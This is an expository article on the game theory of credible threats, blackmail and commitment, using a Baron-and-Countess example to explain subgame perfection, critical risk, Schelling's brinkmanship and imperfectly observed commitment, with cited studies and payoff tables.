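# Common knowledge of rationality and credible threats in bargaining and blackmail

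## What are a credible threat and common knowledge of rationality?

In a threat, one party (the threatener) announces that it will harm another (the target) unless the target meets a demand. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and game theorists analyze threats in blackmail, wage disputes, price wars and diplomacy in the same way. A threat is credible if the target has reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Game theorists often use the word more strictly, to mean that the threatener would want to carry out the threat once the target had refused. Many threats are not credible in this stricter sense, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener too.

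Whether such a threat can work depends on what the two parties believe about each other. A rational person here is one who chooses whatever gives the highest expected payoff, given his or her own beliefs. People have common knowledge of rationality when they are all rational, they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on. A target who knows that the threatener is rational seems to have no reason to fear a threat that he would prefer not to carry out.

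### The Baron and the Countess

A Baron and a Countess have had an affair. The Baron demands money and says that he will reveal the affair if she refuses, although the scandal would ruin them both. The Countess moves first. If she pays, the game ends and he keeps quiet. If she refuses, the Baron decides whether to stay silent or to reveal. The payoffs, with the Baron's first, are:

- she pays: (10, −10)
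- she refuses and he stays silent: (0, 0)
- she refuses and he reveals: (−100, −100)

The pair come from *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong that makes a decision theory argument about a blackmailer who can commit to a policy before his victim chooses. In the post, the Baron can also take the money and still reveal the affair, which leaves him at −90 instead of 10. The shorter game leaves out this option because he would never want to choose it.

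The payoffs cover everything the two of them care about. The Baron's −100 already includes any enjoyment he would get from revenge and any value he places on doing what he thinks his honour demands. If revenge were worth ruin to him, this would be a different game, in which his threat was credible in the strict sense.

### Two equilibria and an empty threat

A strategy is a plan for every point at which a player might have to move. The Countess can pay or refuse. The Baron can plan either to reveal or to stay silent if she refuses, and he needs a plan even if she ends up paying.

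| | Baron plans to reveal if she refuses | Baron plans silence if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Countess pays** | (10, −10) | (10, −10) |
| **Countess refuses** | (−100, −100) | (0, 0) |

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Nash shared the 1994 economics prize with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In his *Award ceremony speech*, Karl-Göran Mäler described the equilibrium as an outcome that no player can improve for himself when everyone correctly anticipates everyone else's strategy.

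Two cells of the table qualify. If the Baron plans to reveal, the Countess does best to pay, since −10 beats −100. Once she is paying, he gets 10 whatever he had planned for a refusal, so he has no reason to change the plan. If he plans silence, she does best to refuse, and he does best to stay silent when she does. The remaining cells fall apart at once: a Countess who expects silence will not pay, and a Baron who expects a refusal will not plan to ruin himself. (Equilibria in which a player chooses at random exist as well. Without randomising, there are just these two.)

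Nash's definition therefore allows two equilibria, one in which the Countess pays because the Baron would reveal if she refused, and one in which she refuses because he would stay silent. But the first is an equilibrium only because the Baron never has to carry out his plan, and backward induction rules it out. This method finds the best choice at the last move, then uses that result to find the best choice at the move before. If the Countess refuses, the Baron moves last. Silence gives him 0 and revelation gives him −100, so he stays silent. Expecting this, the Countess compares 0 from refusing with −10 from paying, and she refuses.

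This way of reasoning is much older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* identify perhaps the earliest case in David Hume's *Treatise* of 1740, where two farmers need each other's help with harvests that ripen at different times. The farmer with the later crop does not help, because her neighbour would have nothing to gain by returning the favour once his own corn was in. His promise to help her would fail for the same reason as the Baron's threat.

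Selten turned the reasoning into a general requirement. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The Baron's choice after a refusal is a subgame with only one player, and revealing is the wrong choice there. The paying equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, while the refusing one is. Mäler credited Selten with excluding equilibria that rest on "empty" threats, which the threatener would have no interest in carrying out. In his Nobel lecture, Selten dated the concept to a 1965 paper and described it as the simplest refinement, where a refinement is a way of discarding some Nash equilibria as unreasonable.

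Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, later renamed the old idea "subgame perfect" because he wanted the word "perfect" for a stricter one. He also observed that a payoff table doesn't show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. The Baron's table would be the same if he had to leave sealed instructions with a lawyer while the Countess was still deciding. In that game he can't reconsider after a refusal, so there is no subgame in which his plan could fail, and both equilibria are subgame perfect. The case against the threat therefore depends on the Baron being free to choose again after she refuses.

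### Knowledge, and knowledge about knowledge

It also depends on what the Countess knows about him. The usual formal definition of "knows" goes back to a model that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. For each person, the model sorts the possible states of the world into groups, called a partition. Two states are in the same group exactly when the person cannot tell them apart. A person knows a fact if it is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state.

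Suppose there are three states:

- *a*: the Baron is rational, and the Countess has secretly read his diary, which proves it
- *b*: the Baron is rational, and she has not read the diary
- *c*: the Baron is not rational and would reveal in a rage whatever it cost him, and she has not read the diary

The Baron knows whether he is rational but not whether the Countess has read the diary, so his groups are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. The Countess knows whether she has read the diary, but without it she cannot tell whether he is rational, so her groups are {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}. Let *R* be the fact that the Baron is rational, which is true in *a* and *b*.

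Let the actual state be *a*. The Countess's group is {*a*} and the Baron's is {*a*, *b*}. *R* is true throughout both groups, so they both know *R*, which makes it mutual knowledge. But the Countess knows *R* only in state *a*, and the Baron cannot rule out *b*, so he does not know that she knows. Let K_C(*R*) be the set of states in which the Countess knows *R*, and define K_B likewise for the Baron. Then K_C(*R*) = {*a*} and K_B(*R*) = {*a*, *b*}, while K_B(K_C(*R*)) is empty, because neither of the Baron's groups fits inside {*a*}. Common knowledge requires every such chain, of any length, to hold, and this one fails at the second step, so *R* is not common knowledge.

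A quicker way to check is to start at the actual state, step to any state that somebody cannot tell apart from it, and keep stepping in the same way. If no series of steps reaches a state where the fact is false, the fact is common knowledge. The Baron cannot tell *a* from *b*, and the Countess cannot tell *b* from *c*, where *R* is false, so *R* is not common knowledge at *a*. If the Countess tells the Baron to his face that she has read the diary, and he can see that this is true, he can tell *a* from *b*. No step then leads out of *a*, so his rationality is common knowledge, even though neither of them has learned anything new about his character.

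Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, point out that the model assumes each person already knows how the other's states are sorted. Without this assumption, "he does not know that she knows" would not make sense. The Baron, for example, has to be aware that there is a diary she might have read. The assumption is harmless when both parties start from the same agreed facts and then receive separate pieces of news. It is much less obvious when two people start with their own views of the world.

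Knowledge in this sense is always true, because a person's group always contains the actual state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) lists truth as the first of five axioms for knowledge. The other four alone give an account of belief, which can be false. Common belief is the same endless chain with "believes" in place of "knows". The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, later thought it a poor choice, because what he had analysed came with "no assurance that it will be knowledge". Dekel and Gul use the separate term "certainty" for belief with probability 1, which can also be mistaken.

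The distinction between knowledge and belief matters in practice for threats. If the Countess knows that the Baron is rational, she will dismiss any display of irrationality as acting. If she only believes it, however firmly, a convincing performance may change her mind, and her new belief may be false and greatly to his advantage. The distinction also matters for theoretical results. Aumann derived backward induction from common knowledge of rationality in 1995, but Dekel and Gul report that others found that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction.

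### How much the Countess needs to know

The Countess's decision to refuse requires far less than common knowledge of rationality. Given that she is rational and knows the payoffs, she only needs to know that the Baron will choose rationally if the last move comes, which includes his seeing that revelation would leave him worse off. His beliefs about her don't matter, because she has already refused by the time he chooses, and he only has to compare 0 with −100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about Hume's farmers, where the outcome follows even if the last mover has no idea whether the first is rational or understands the game. In state *a*, then, the Countess refuses, although the Baron's rationality is not common knowledge there. In state *b*, he is just as rational, but she cannot be sure of it and may pay.

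Each extra move in a game generally adds a link to the chain of knowledge the players need. Suppose the Baron must first decide whether to make his demand, and that making it costs him 1. To see that the demand is pointless, he must predict her refusal, which requires knowing that she is rational and that she knows he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a four-move game called the Centipede, in which two players take turns either to stop or to pass. If both could trust each other to keep passing, each could expect 3. Under backward induction, the first player stops at once and each gets 1. To reach this result, the first player must know, among other things, that the second knows that the first knows that the second is rational. It is much harder to imagine a person knowing this than knowing the single fact the Countess needs.

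### Threats that work anyway

By this reasoning, the Baron's letter should be ignored. Yet people do pay blackmailers who would also ruin themselves by carrying out their threats, and governments have long taken threats of nuclear retaliation seriously, although carrying one out could destroy the country that made it.

Part of the explanation may be that people hesitate to risk much on someone else's rationality, even one move ahead. Beard and Beil (1994) tested this in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* with a two-move game for money. The first player could take a safe $9.75, which left $3 for the second player, or hand over the decision. The second player then chose whether the payoffs would be $10 for the first player and $5 for himself, or $3 and $4.75. A rational second player takes the $5, so by backward induction the first player should hand over the decision.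 According to figures collected in *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011), 66% of the 35 first players took the safe $9.75, and 83% of the second players who got to choose took the $5.

It was reasonable for first players to keep the safe sum. Handing over gained them 25 cents if it went well and lost them $6.75 if it didn't, so it paid only if they were at least 96% sure of the other player. At the 83% rate that Beard and Beil observed among about a dozen people, handing over would have earned $8.83 on average, less than the safe sum. When they cut the safe sum to $7, only 20% of first players kept it.

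The size of the other player's stake also affects how people play. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran two versions of a similar game. A second player who chose badly gave up 60 cents in the first version and 2 cents in the second. The subgame-perfect outcome is the same in both, since a rational player prefers 2 cents to nothing, but the share of first players who played safe rose from 16% to 52%.

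These experiments involved no threats, so they bear on the Countess only indirectly, and their implications for her are mixed. The Baron would lose a great deal by revealing, which should reassure her. But she would also lose a great deal if she misjudged him, and unlike the second players in the experiments, he has a strong reason to make her doubt his good sense. The puzzle is how a threat can influence its target when carrying it out would plainly be the threatener's worst option, and how sure the target must be of his rationality to ignore it safely.

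## Why can the target's belief about the threatener matter more than the truth?

The Countess's best choice depends on how likely she thinks the Baron is to reveal the affair if she refuses to pay, not on what he would actually do. Let *p* be her estimate of that probability. Refusing gives her −100*p* on average, while paying gives her −10. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1, so she does better to pay if *p* is higher and to refuse if it is lower. (At exactly 0.1 she has no preference, and we assume for simplicity that she pays.)

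The economist Daniel Ellsberg analyzed threats in this way in a 1959 lecture, later published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The lecture describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg observed that most threats have an inherent implausibility that the threatener has to overcome. How plausible a threat must be to work depends on the victim's payoffs.

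### The critical probability

In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, Casselman quotes Ellsberg's account of an example from a December 1958 newspaper. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid in front of a New York bank teller. In a note, she said that the liquid was acid, that she would throw it in his face if he refused, and that she had two men in the bank. The teller handed over $3,420.

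He might have reasoned as the Countess did in the last section. In InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), the columnist Tim Harford points out that after a refusal, the woman's best option would have been to pick up her glass and try another bank. Throwing the acid would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence. When police caught her at a second robbery, the glass contained tap water.

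Casselman gives the teller some illustrative numbers. He suffers damage of 0 if he resists and she gives up, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she punishes him. Resisting costs him 100*p* on average, so he should comply if *p* is above 1/5. More generally, let *a* be the target's payoff from refusing without punishment, *b* the payoff from paying, and *w* the payoff from refusing and being punished, with *a* > *b* > *w*. Refusing is worth (1 − *p*)*a* + *pw*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *p* gives the critical probability:

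*p*\* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *w*)

The top of the fraction is what the target gives up by paying, and the bottom is what the target would lose if punished. For the Countess, the fraction is 10/100. Ellsberg called this fraction the "critical risk".

The formula includes only the target's payoffs. The Baron's ruin affects the Countess's choice only to the extent that it makes her doubt he would carry out the threat. Schelling, an economist working on the same problems at the same time, made this point in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reproduced in *Nations have been known to bluff*. He wrote that how much a threat would hurt the threatener need not matter much if the other side believes it. His example was pedestrians who make trucks stop by walking out against the lights.

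The formula also suggests that making payment more expensive can protect a target. If the Baron demanded 50 instead of 10, the Countess would pay only if she thought revelation was at least 50% likely. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a collection of quotations from his 1960 book, includes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. If the demand were still 10, a fine of more than 90 would push the Countess's critical probability above 1, so no threat of revelation could make her pay. By contrast, the money wasn't the bank teller's own, so even a very small chance of acid in the face was reason enough for him to hand it over. Harford says this is why banks brought in locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

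In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used the same kind of ratio to study nuclear war. Soviet leaders deciding whether to launch a surprise attack had to consider the chance that the United States would attack them first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 0 to them, striking first −30 and being struck first −100. They would then prefer to strike if they thought the chance of an American attack was above 30%. If the Americans moved their missiles to submarines that could survive a Soviet attack, striking first might be worth only −80, and the critical risk would rise to 80%.

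Ellsberg warned against doing the reverse by placing vulnerable missiles in Europe. The missiles would be easy to destroy in a Soviet surprise attack but useful in an American one, so they could both lower the Soviet critical risk and increase Soviet fear of an attack. The United States could therefore provoke a Soviet attack even if it never intended to start a war.

### Four combinations of truth and belief

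Say that the Countess "believes" the threat if she puts the chance of revelation at 10% or more. There are then four cases, with the Baron's payoff first:

| | She believes the threat | She does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **He would reveal** | She pays: (10, −10) | She refuses and he reveals: (−100, −100) |
| **He would not reveal** | She pays: (10, −10) | She refuses and he stays silent: (0, 0) |

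If she believes him, both rows are the same. She pays the Baron and may never find out whether he was bluffing. The truth affects the payoffs only if she refuses. In the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) makes the general point that a threatener has to give something up only if the threat fails, whereas someone who makes a promise has to do so only if it succeeds.

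The worst case for both the threatener and the target is a true threat that the target doesn't believe. Slantchev's example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet territory. The device is perfectly reliable, but it deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told the Americans about it.

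In the top row, the Baron and the Countess both gain if she believes him. In the bottom row, he gains 10 and she loses 10. His word alone is therefore weak evidence, since a bluffing Baron would also swear that he meant it. If she wrongly believes him, she loses 10 that she could have kept, while if she wrongly doubts him, she loses 100 instead of 10, which is 90 more. The two risks balance when she thinks there is a 10% chance that he means it, because a 90% chance of losing 10 unnecessarily is as bad as a 10% chance of losing an extra 90.

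### What the Baron has to believe about her

The Baron faces a similar calculation. Suppose he can bind himself to go through with the revelation if she refuses, and let *q* be the probability he assigns to her paying. Binding himself gives him 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average. Making no threat gives him 0, so binding himself is at least as good only if *q* is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

If he bluffs without binding himself, he gets 10*q*, which is never negative, so he risks nothing by trying in a single game. Binding himself is worth it only if it makes her much more likely to pay. If a bluff would work half the time, it is worth 5 to him, and a binding threat would have to work more than 95% of the time to do better.

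If the Countess saw that the Baron was committed to his threat and calculated the consequences, she would certainly pay. His threat could fail if she didn't see his commitment, didn't believe it, or had committed herself to refusing before he made it. She may also have a threat of her own. Harford reports Judge Richard Posner's observation that a blackmail victim who is not a criminal can threaten to go to the police. Her threat is credible in the strict sense, unlike the Baron's, because once the secret is out she has nothing to lose by carrying it out.

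### Four ways to make a threat plausible

Ellsberg listed four main ways a threatener can raise the victim's estimate. The most direct is to bind himself irrevocably. The Baron could leave the love letters with a lawyer who will publish them if the Countess refuses and will ignore any later instructions. As long as she knows about the arrangement, her estimate goes to 100%.

The Baron can also put up a forfeit, something he will lose if the Countess refuses to pay and he then stays silent. He would lose 100 by revealing the secret, so he would prefer to reveal it only if the forfeit were worth more than 100. The forfeit need not be money. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes governments that stake their national honour and prestige on carrying out a threat, so that they would lose both by backing down. A smaller forfeit may be enough if the Countess is unsure how much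 the scandal would harm the Baron. If she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that he would lose less than 60 from it, a forfeit of 60 will make her pay.

That kind of uncertainty can work without any forfeit, and Ellsberg's list of techniques also included making the victim unsure of what would be rational. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't protect a target who is unsure what the threatener wants. Suppose the Countess hears that the Baron is bankrupt and about to leave the country for good. He may no longer care about the scandal and may enjoy his revenge. If she gives this a 10% chance, she should pay, even if she is certain that he is rational.

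Finally, the threatener can appear irrational. If the Countess thinks there is a 10% chance that the Baron would carry out his threat in a rage, even if doing so hurt him, she should pay, so a perfectly rational Baron gains by seeming less rational than he is. Writers on nuclear strategy call this the "rationality of irrationality". Harford suggests that seeming irrational helped the bank robber, because an elderly woman who holds up a bank has already shown that she is unusual.

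The phrase covers two claims, that it can help to *seem* irrational and that it can help to *be* irrational. In a single game, the Baron loses nothing if his pretense fails. A man who really would reveal doesn't have to pretend, which may make him more convincing, but he ends up with −100 if the Countess still doesn't believe him. Ellsberg included both possibilities and gave Hitler as his example of actual irrationality. Whether leaders have gained by feigning madness is a question for historical evidence. Irrationality can also protect a target. Schelling noted that threats often fail to control madmen, as well as small children.

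### Leaving something to chance

A threat of certain ruin is far larger than the Baron needs, since a 10% chance of ruin would be enough. Schelling built on this idea in what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, explain it as a way to scale down a threat that is too big: the threatener creates a risk of disaster instead of promising it.

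Suppose the Baron gives the letters to a lawyer along with an urn that holds 100 balls, 11 of them black. If the Countess refuses, the lawyer will draw one ball and publish the letters if it is black. Refusing now gives her −11 on average, which is worse than −10, so she should pay. The Baron's average loss from a refusal falls from 100 to 11, so he can be less confident that she will pay. If *q* is the probability he gives to her paying, the threat is worth making when 10*q* − 11(1 − *q*) is above 0. That requires *q* to be above 11/21, or about 52%, compared with 91% for the full threat.

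This works only if the Baron cannot stop the lawyer after a black ball comes out, because he would certainly want to. Dixit and colleagues call the technique "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens.

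Real risks are harder to control and check than the number of balls in the urn, and in a crisis each side may badly misjudge them. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw its nuclear missiles from the island. According to Dixit and colleagues, the Soviet leadership had decided that day not to let the crisis lead to war, and three days later it was willing to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. The Americans knew none of this. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then raised his terms, apparently in part because the US Navy was enforcing the blockade so mildly. Meanwhile a missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, and American planners prepared an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday.

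Dixit and colleagues conclude that the risk of nuclear war was "frighteningly high". They also argue that both sides faced the growing danger and each was waiting for the other to back down, so it is too simple to describe the crisis as a threat by one side. The Baron has the same problem on a small scale. He loses 11 on average with each draw from the urn, more than the 10 he hopes to win. If the Countess refuses once and the ball is white, he has good reason not to arrange another draw, and she may refuse because she expects him to stop.

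### Where the argument breaks down

The claim that belief matters more than truth depends on the Baron and the Countess meeting only once. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a post on LessWrong, describes an extortionist with twenty targets. If one of them resists, he carries out the threat, and the other nineteen give in. With the Baron's payoffs, he would lose 100 by ruining himself over one refusal and then gain 190 from the other targets, assuming he could still blackmail them after being ruined. He would then want to carry out the threat, and what he would do after a refusal would matter more than in a single meeting, because it would determine what all his later targets believe.

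The simple game also assumes that paying ends the matter. A guest on Trending Globally, a politics podcast, says that weak states often believe a strong state's threat but expect the strong state to harm them even if they comply. Suppose the Countess thinks there is a probability *s* that the Baron will reveal the affair after she has paid. Paying then gives her −10 − 100*s*, so she should pay only if *p* is at least 0.1 + *s*. This is a serious problem for a Baron who pretends to be mad. If his performance convinces her that he is 40% likely to reveal the affair if she refuses and 35% likely to reveal it if she pays, she should not pay.

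Targets also don't always calculate. The bank teller had moments to decide, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art because the payoffs and risks are subjective. Still, people seem to respond to the critical probability in roughly the right direction. When Beard and Beil cut the safe sum in their experiment, first players needed to be only 57% sure of the other player instead of 96%, and far fewer of them took the safe sum.

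The assumption that most favours the Baron is that the Countess keeps the estimate he leads her to form. In practice she has a strong reason to investigate. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he would reveal, paying without knowing costs her 10. If she could learn the truth first, she would pay only when the threat was real, at an average cost of 1, so the information is worth 9 to her. Later game theorists included such beliefs in their models. The 1987 article *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, for example, reworked the idea of critical risk in a model of a nuclear crisis where neither side has complete information about the other.

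A Countess who thinks this way will also consider why the Baron is raging at her. Suppose she starts with a 5% chance that he is dangerous, and that a dangerous Baron would always rage. If a harmless one would rage 40% of the time, seeing him rage raises her estimate to almost 12%, and she pays. But a harmless Baron loses nothing by raging and might gain 10, so he would always do it, and her estimate would stay at 5%. To change her mind, he would have to do something that a bluffer would lose too much by doing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions carrying out part of the threat in advance as one possibility.

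## When does binding oneself to a threat work, and when does it fail?

A bluffing Baron loses nothing by raging, so his rage proves little. But if he gives the letters to a lawyer who will publish them if the Countess refuses to pay, he changes what will happen when she refuses. We can add this to the game as a new first move, in which the Baron decides whether to bind himself. Binding himself costs 1 in lawyer's fees. The Countess sees what he has done and then decides whether to pay. If he has bound himself, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays. If he hasn't, she expects him not to publish, so she refuses. The Baron therefore gets 9 if he binds himself and 0 if he doesn't.

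The threat now works between two rational people who know everything about each other, because the Baron has no choice left to make after a refusal.

### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling explored such moves in a 1956 essay on bargaining, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Because it is easier to convince people of something true than of something false, the buyer makes it true by betting a third party $5,000 that he will not go above $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees this can take $16,000 or find another buyer.

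An army that burns the bridges behind it commits itself to fight, since it can no longer retreat. A bargainer can also send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, or one with different incentives. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Union leaders can put their own positions at risk by persuading their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than $2 an hour. They then can't easily accept $1.60. This works only if the members find out what was offered and agreed, so an employer may try to keep the talks secret.

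In each case, one side gives up its ability to prevent the harm and leaves the decision to the other. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which responsibility depends on who could still have prevented an accident. If one driver is going too fast to stop and a second driver realises it, the second has to give way.

A commitment that relies on a third party can fail if the third party can be bribed. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the Baron's lawyer could be bribed too. After a refusal, the Baron and the Countess would each lose 100 if the letters were published, so between them they would pay up to 200 to have the letters burned. If the Countess expects the lawyer to accept a modest bribe, she can refuse and let the Baron pay it. The Baron needs a lawyer whom neither of them can reach, or one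 who would lose more than 200 by burning the letters. Schelling imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose success would depend on never renegotiating them.

Targets can use the same methods, but they have to act before the threatener is committed. One of Schelling's examples is the numbered traffic ticket that nobody can erase. If a police officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver can no longer threaten the officer into dropping the matter.

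### Threats as the starting point of a bargain

So far the Baron has fixed both the punishment and the price. John Nash's 1953 model separates the two. Each party first chooses a threat, and then they bargain over the terms. If they fail to agree, an outside mechanism carries out both threats, and what each party then gets is its fallback payoff. When money can pass freely between them, Nash's solution gives each party its fallback payoff plus half of what they jointly gain by agreeing.

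Under this rule the Baron gets nothing by threatening to reveal. His threat makes the fallback −100 for each of them. Agreement saves them 200 in total, which they split equally, so both end up at 0.

Suppose instead that the scandal would cost the Baron only 60. The fallback is then −60 for him and −100 for her. Agreement saves 160, so each gains 80, and the Countess pays him 20. Now suppose she can also threaten to report his tax fraud, which would cost him 30 and her 10. If both make their threats, the fallback is −90 for him and −110 for her. Agreement saves 200, so each gains 100, and she pays him only 10. Neither would do better by dropping their own threat, because without hers she would pay 20, and without his he would pay her 10.

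In Nash's model, the payment is always half the difference between the Countess's loss and the Baron's, so a threat is more useful the more her loss exceeds his. The Baron's loss matters here, though it doesn't affect the critical probability, because nobody in Nash's model can commit to a price. A Baron who can bind himself to "10 or ruin" gets 10 from a Countess who would owe him nothing under Nash's rule.

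### When the target may not see the commitment

The Baron's visit to the lawyer is useful only if the Countess learns about it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first, rather than just reducing it.

Suppose the Countess relies on her maid, who reports whether the Baron has bound himself and is right 99% of the time. If neither the Baron nor the Countess randomises, the only equilibrium is the one in which he does nothing and she refuses to pay. "He binds himself and she pays" is not an equilibrium, because if the Countess is sure that he has bound himself, she will treat a report that he hasn't as a mistake and pay anyway. The Baron can then skip the lawyer, save the fee and get 10 instead of 9. If she is sure that he has not bound himself, she will refuse whatever the maid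 reports, and he would lose 101 by binding himself.

This argument depends on the fee. If the Baron could bind himself for free, he would have no reason to avoid doing so, and the paying equilibrium would survive the noise.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If players can randomise, there is always an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. In such an equilibrium of the Baron's game, the Baron binds himself with probability 11/12. The Countess always pays if the maid reports that he has bound himself, and pays about 89% of the time if the maid reports that he hasn't.

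To see why the Countess would pay after being told that the Baron is free, imagine 1,200 such Barons. Of these, 1,100 have bound themselves, and the maid wrongly reports 11 of them as free. The other 100 are free, and the maid correctly reports 99 of them. Among the 110 Barons reported as free, 10% are therefore bound. This is exactly the Countess's critical probability, at which she is indifferent between paying and refusing, so she is willing to randomise. She pays with odds that make the Baron indifferent too, since he gets about 8.9 on average whether or not he binds himself. That is almost as much as the 9 he would get if she could see perfectly whether he was bound.

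As the maid becomes more accurate, the Baron's probability of binding himself approaches 1. But if she is wrong more than 7.5% of the time, the equilibrium no longer exists and he never binds himself.

The mixed equilibrium requires the Countess to choose exactly the right odds, but she has no personal reason to pay 89% of the time instead of 50%. There are also other equilibria. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes them for Bagwell's example with a 99% accurate signal. In one, the leader never commits, in another he rarely does, and in the third he nearly always does. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of how players select among equilibria to argue for the third.

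Experiments give them some support. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play three versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted, and the results gave some evidence for the equilibrium near full commitment.

A target may also have to pay to find out whether a commitment has been made. If the Countess is already sure what the Baron has done, she won't pay even a penny to check, and if she won't check, he has no reason to pay the lawyer. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking makes payoffs the same as if the commitment were invisible. Allowing for players who make occasional mistakes restores the value of commitment. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) shows that if the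 second player can choose how precise a signal to buy, there is also a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of committing. The Baron can avoid much of this problem by bringing the proof to the Countess himself.

### When both sides commit

Schelling saw another danger in bargaining by letter. Suppose a signed offer is absolutely binding, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. The buyer may sign at $16,000 while the seller is signing at $19,000. Both would have preferred a deal at either price to no deal, but neither can now accept the other's offer.

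Game theorists study this problem with a game called Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, he loses 10 and the other gains 10. If neither does, both lose 100. In two of the game's equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, both randomise, each going straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can force the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

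Blackmail is slightly different, because the Countess gains nothing by committing at the same moment as the Baron. Leaving out the lawyer's fee, the payoffs are:

| | She binds herself to refuse | She stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **He binds himself to punish refusal** | (−100, −100) | (10, −10) |
| **He stays free** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the blackmailer binds himself to his threat, his target does better if she is still free to give in, and if he doesn't, her choice makes no difference. Binding herself to refuse helps her only if he sees it in time to change his plans, in which case he leaves her alone and she saves 10. Each therefore wants to commit first, and this pressure grows when the bargainers are programs that can commit very quickly.

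Ordinary negotiations can break down for the same reason. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published a model in which two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit to a demand. Each then learns privately how much they would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. If their demands are incompatible and neither backs down, there is no deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why rational people would take this risk. Two heirs are dividing 100. Either can try to commit to demanding 80, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If neither succeeds, they split the money equally. If one succeeds, the other accepts 20. If both succeed, they get nothing.

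Suppose the first heir expects the second to try. Trying as well gives him 37.5 on average, while holding back gives him 35. If he expects her not to try, trying gives him 65 and holding back gives him 50. He should try in either case, and so should she. As a result, they get nothing a quarter of the time and average 37.5 each, although they could have had 50 each for certain. This can happen even when both are perfectly rational and their rationality is common knowledge.

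More reliable commitments don't necessarily make matters worse. If attempts succeeded 90% of the time, an heir who expected the other to try to commit would get 9.5 by trying too and 23 by holding back. The heirs would be playing a version of Chicken, in which one of them can avoid conflicting commitments by holding back.

### What to commit to, and who should go first

A Baron who binds himself to reveal the affair whether or not the Countess pays gets no money, because she gains nothing by paying. He has to commit to revealing it only if she refuses. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) studied unconditional and conditional commitments of this kind in *Commitment and Extortion*. They assumed that players commit in a fixed order, that every commitment is absolutely binding, and that players can make their actions depend on the actions of those who commit later. They call a set of commitments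 an "extortion" if each player has made the best commitment available, given the earlier ones.

One of their examples has these payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Row moves first in the ordinary version of this game. If he chooses top, Column's best reply is left, and each gets 2. Column would prefer the 3 he gets at bottom left, but committing unconditionally to left wouldn't get it, since Row would still choose top. Column can get it by committing to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row then chooses between 0 and 1, so he plays bottom and Column gets 3. As in the Baron's case, carrying out the threat would hurt Column too, leaving him with 0 instead of 2.

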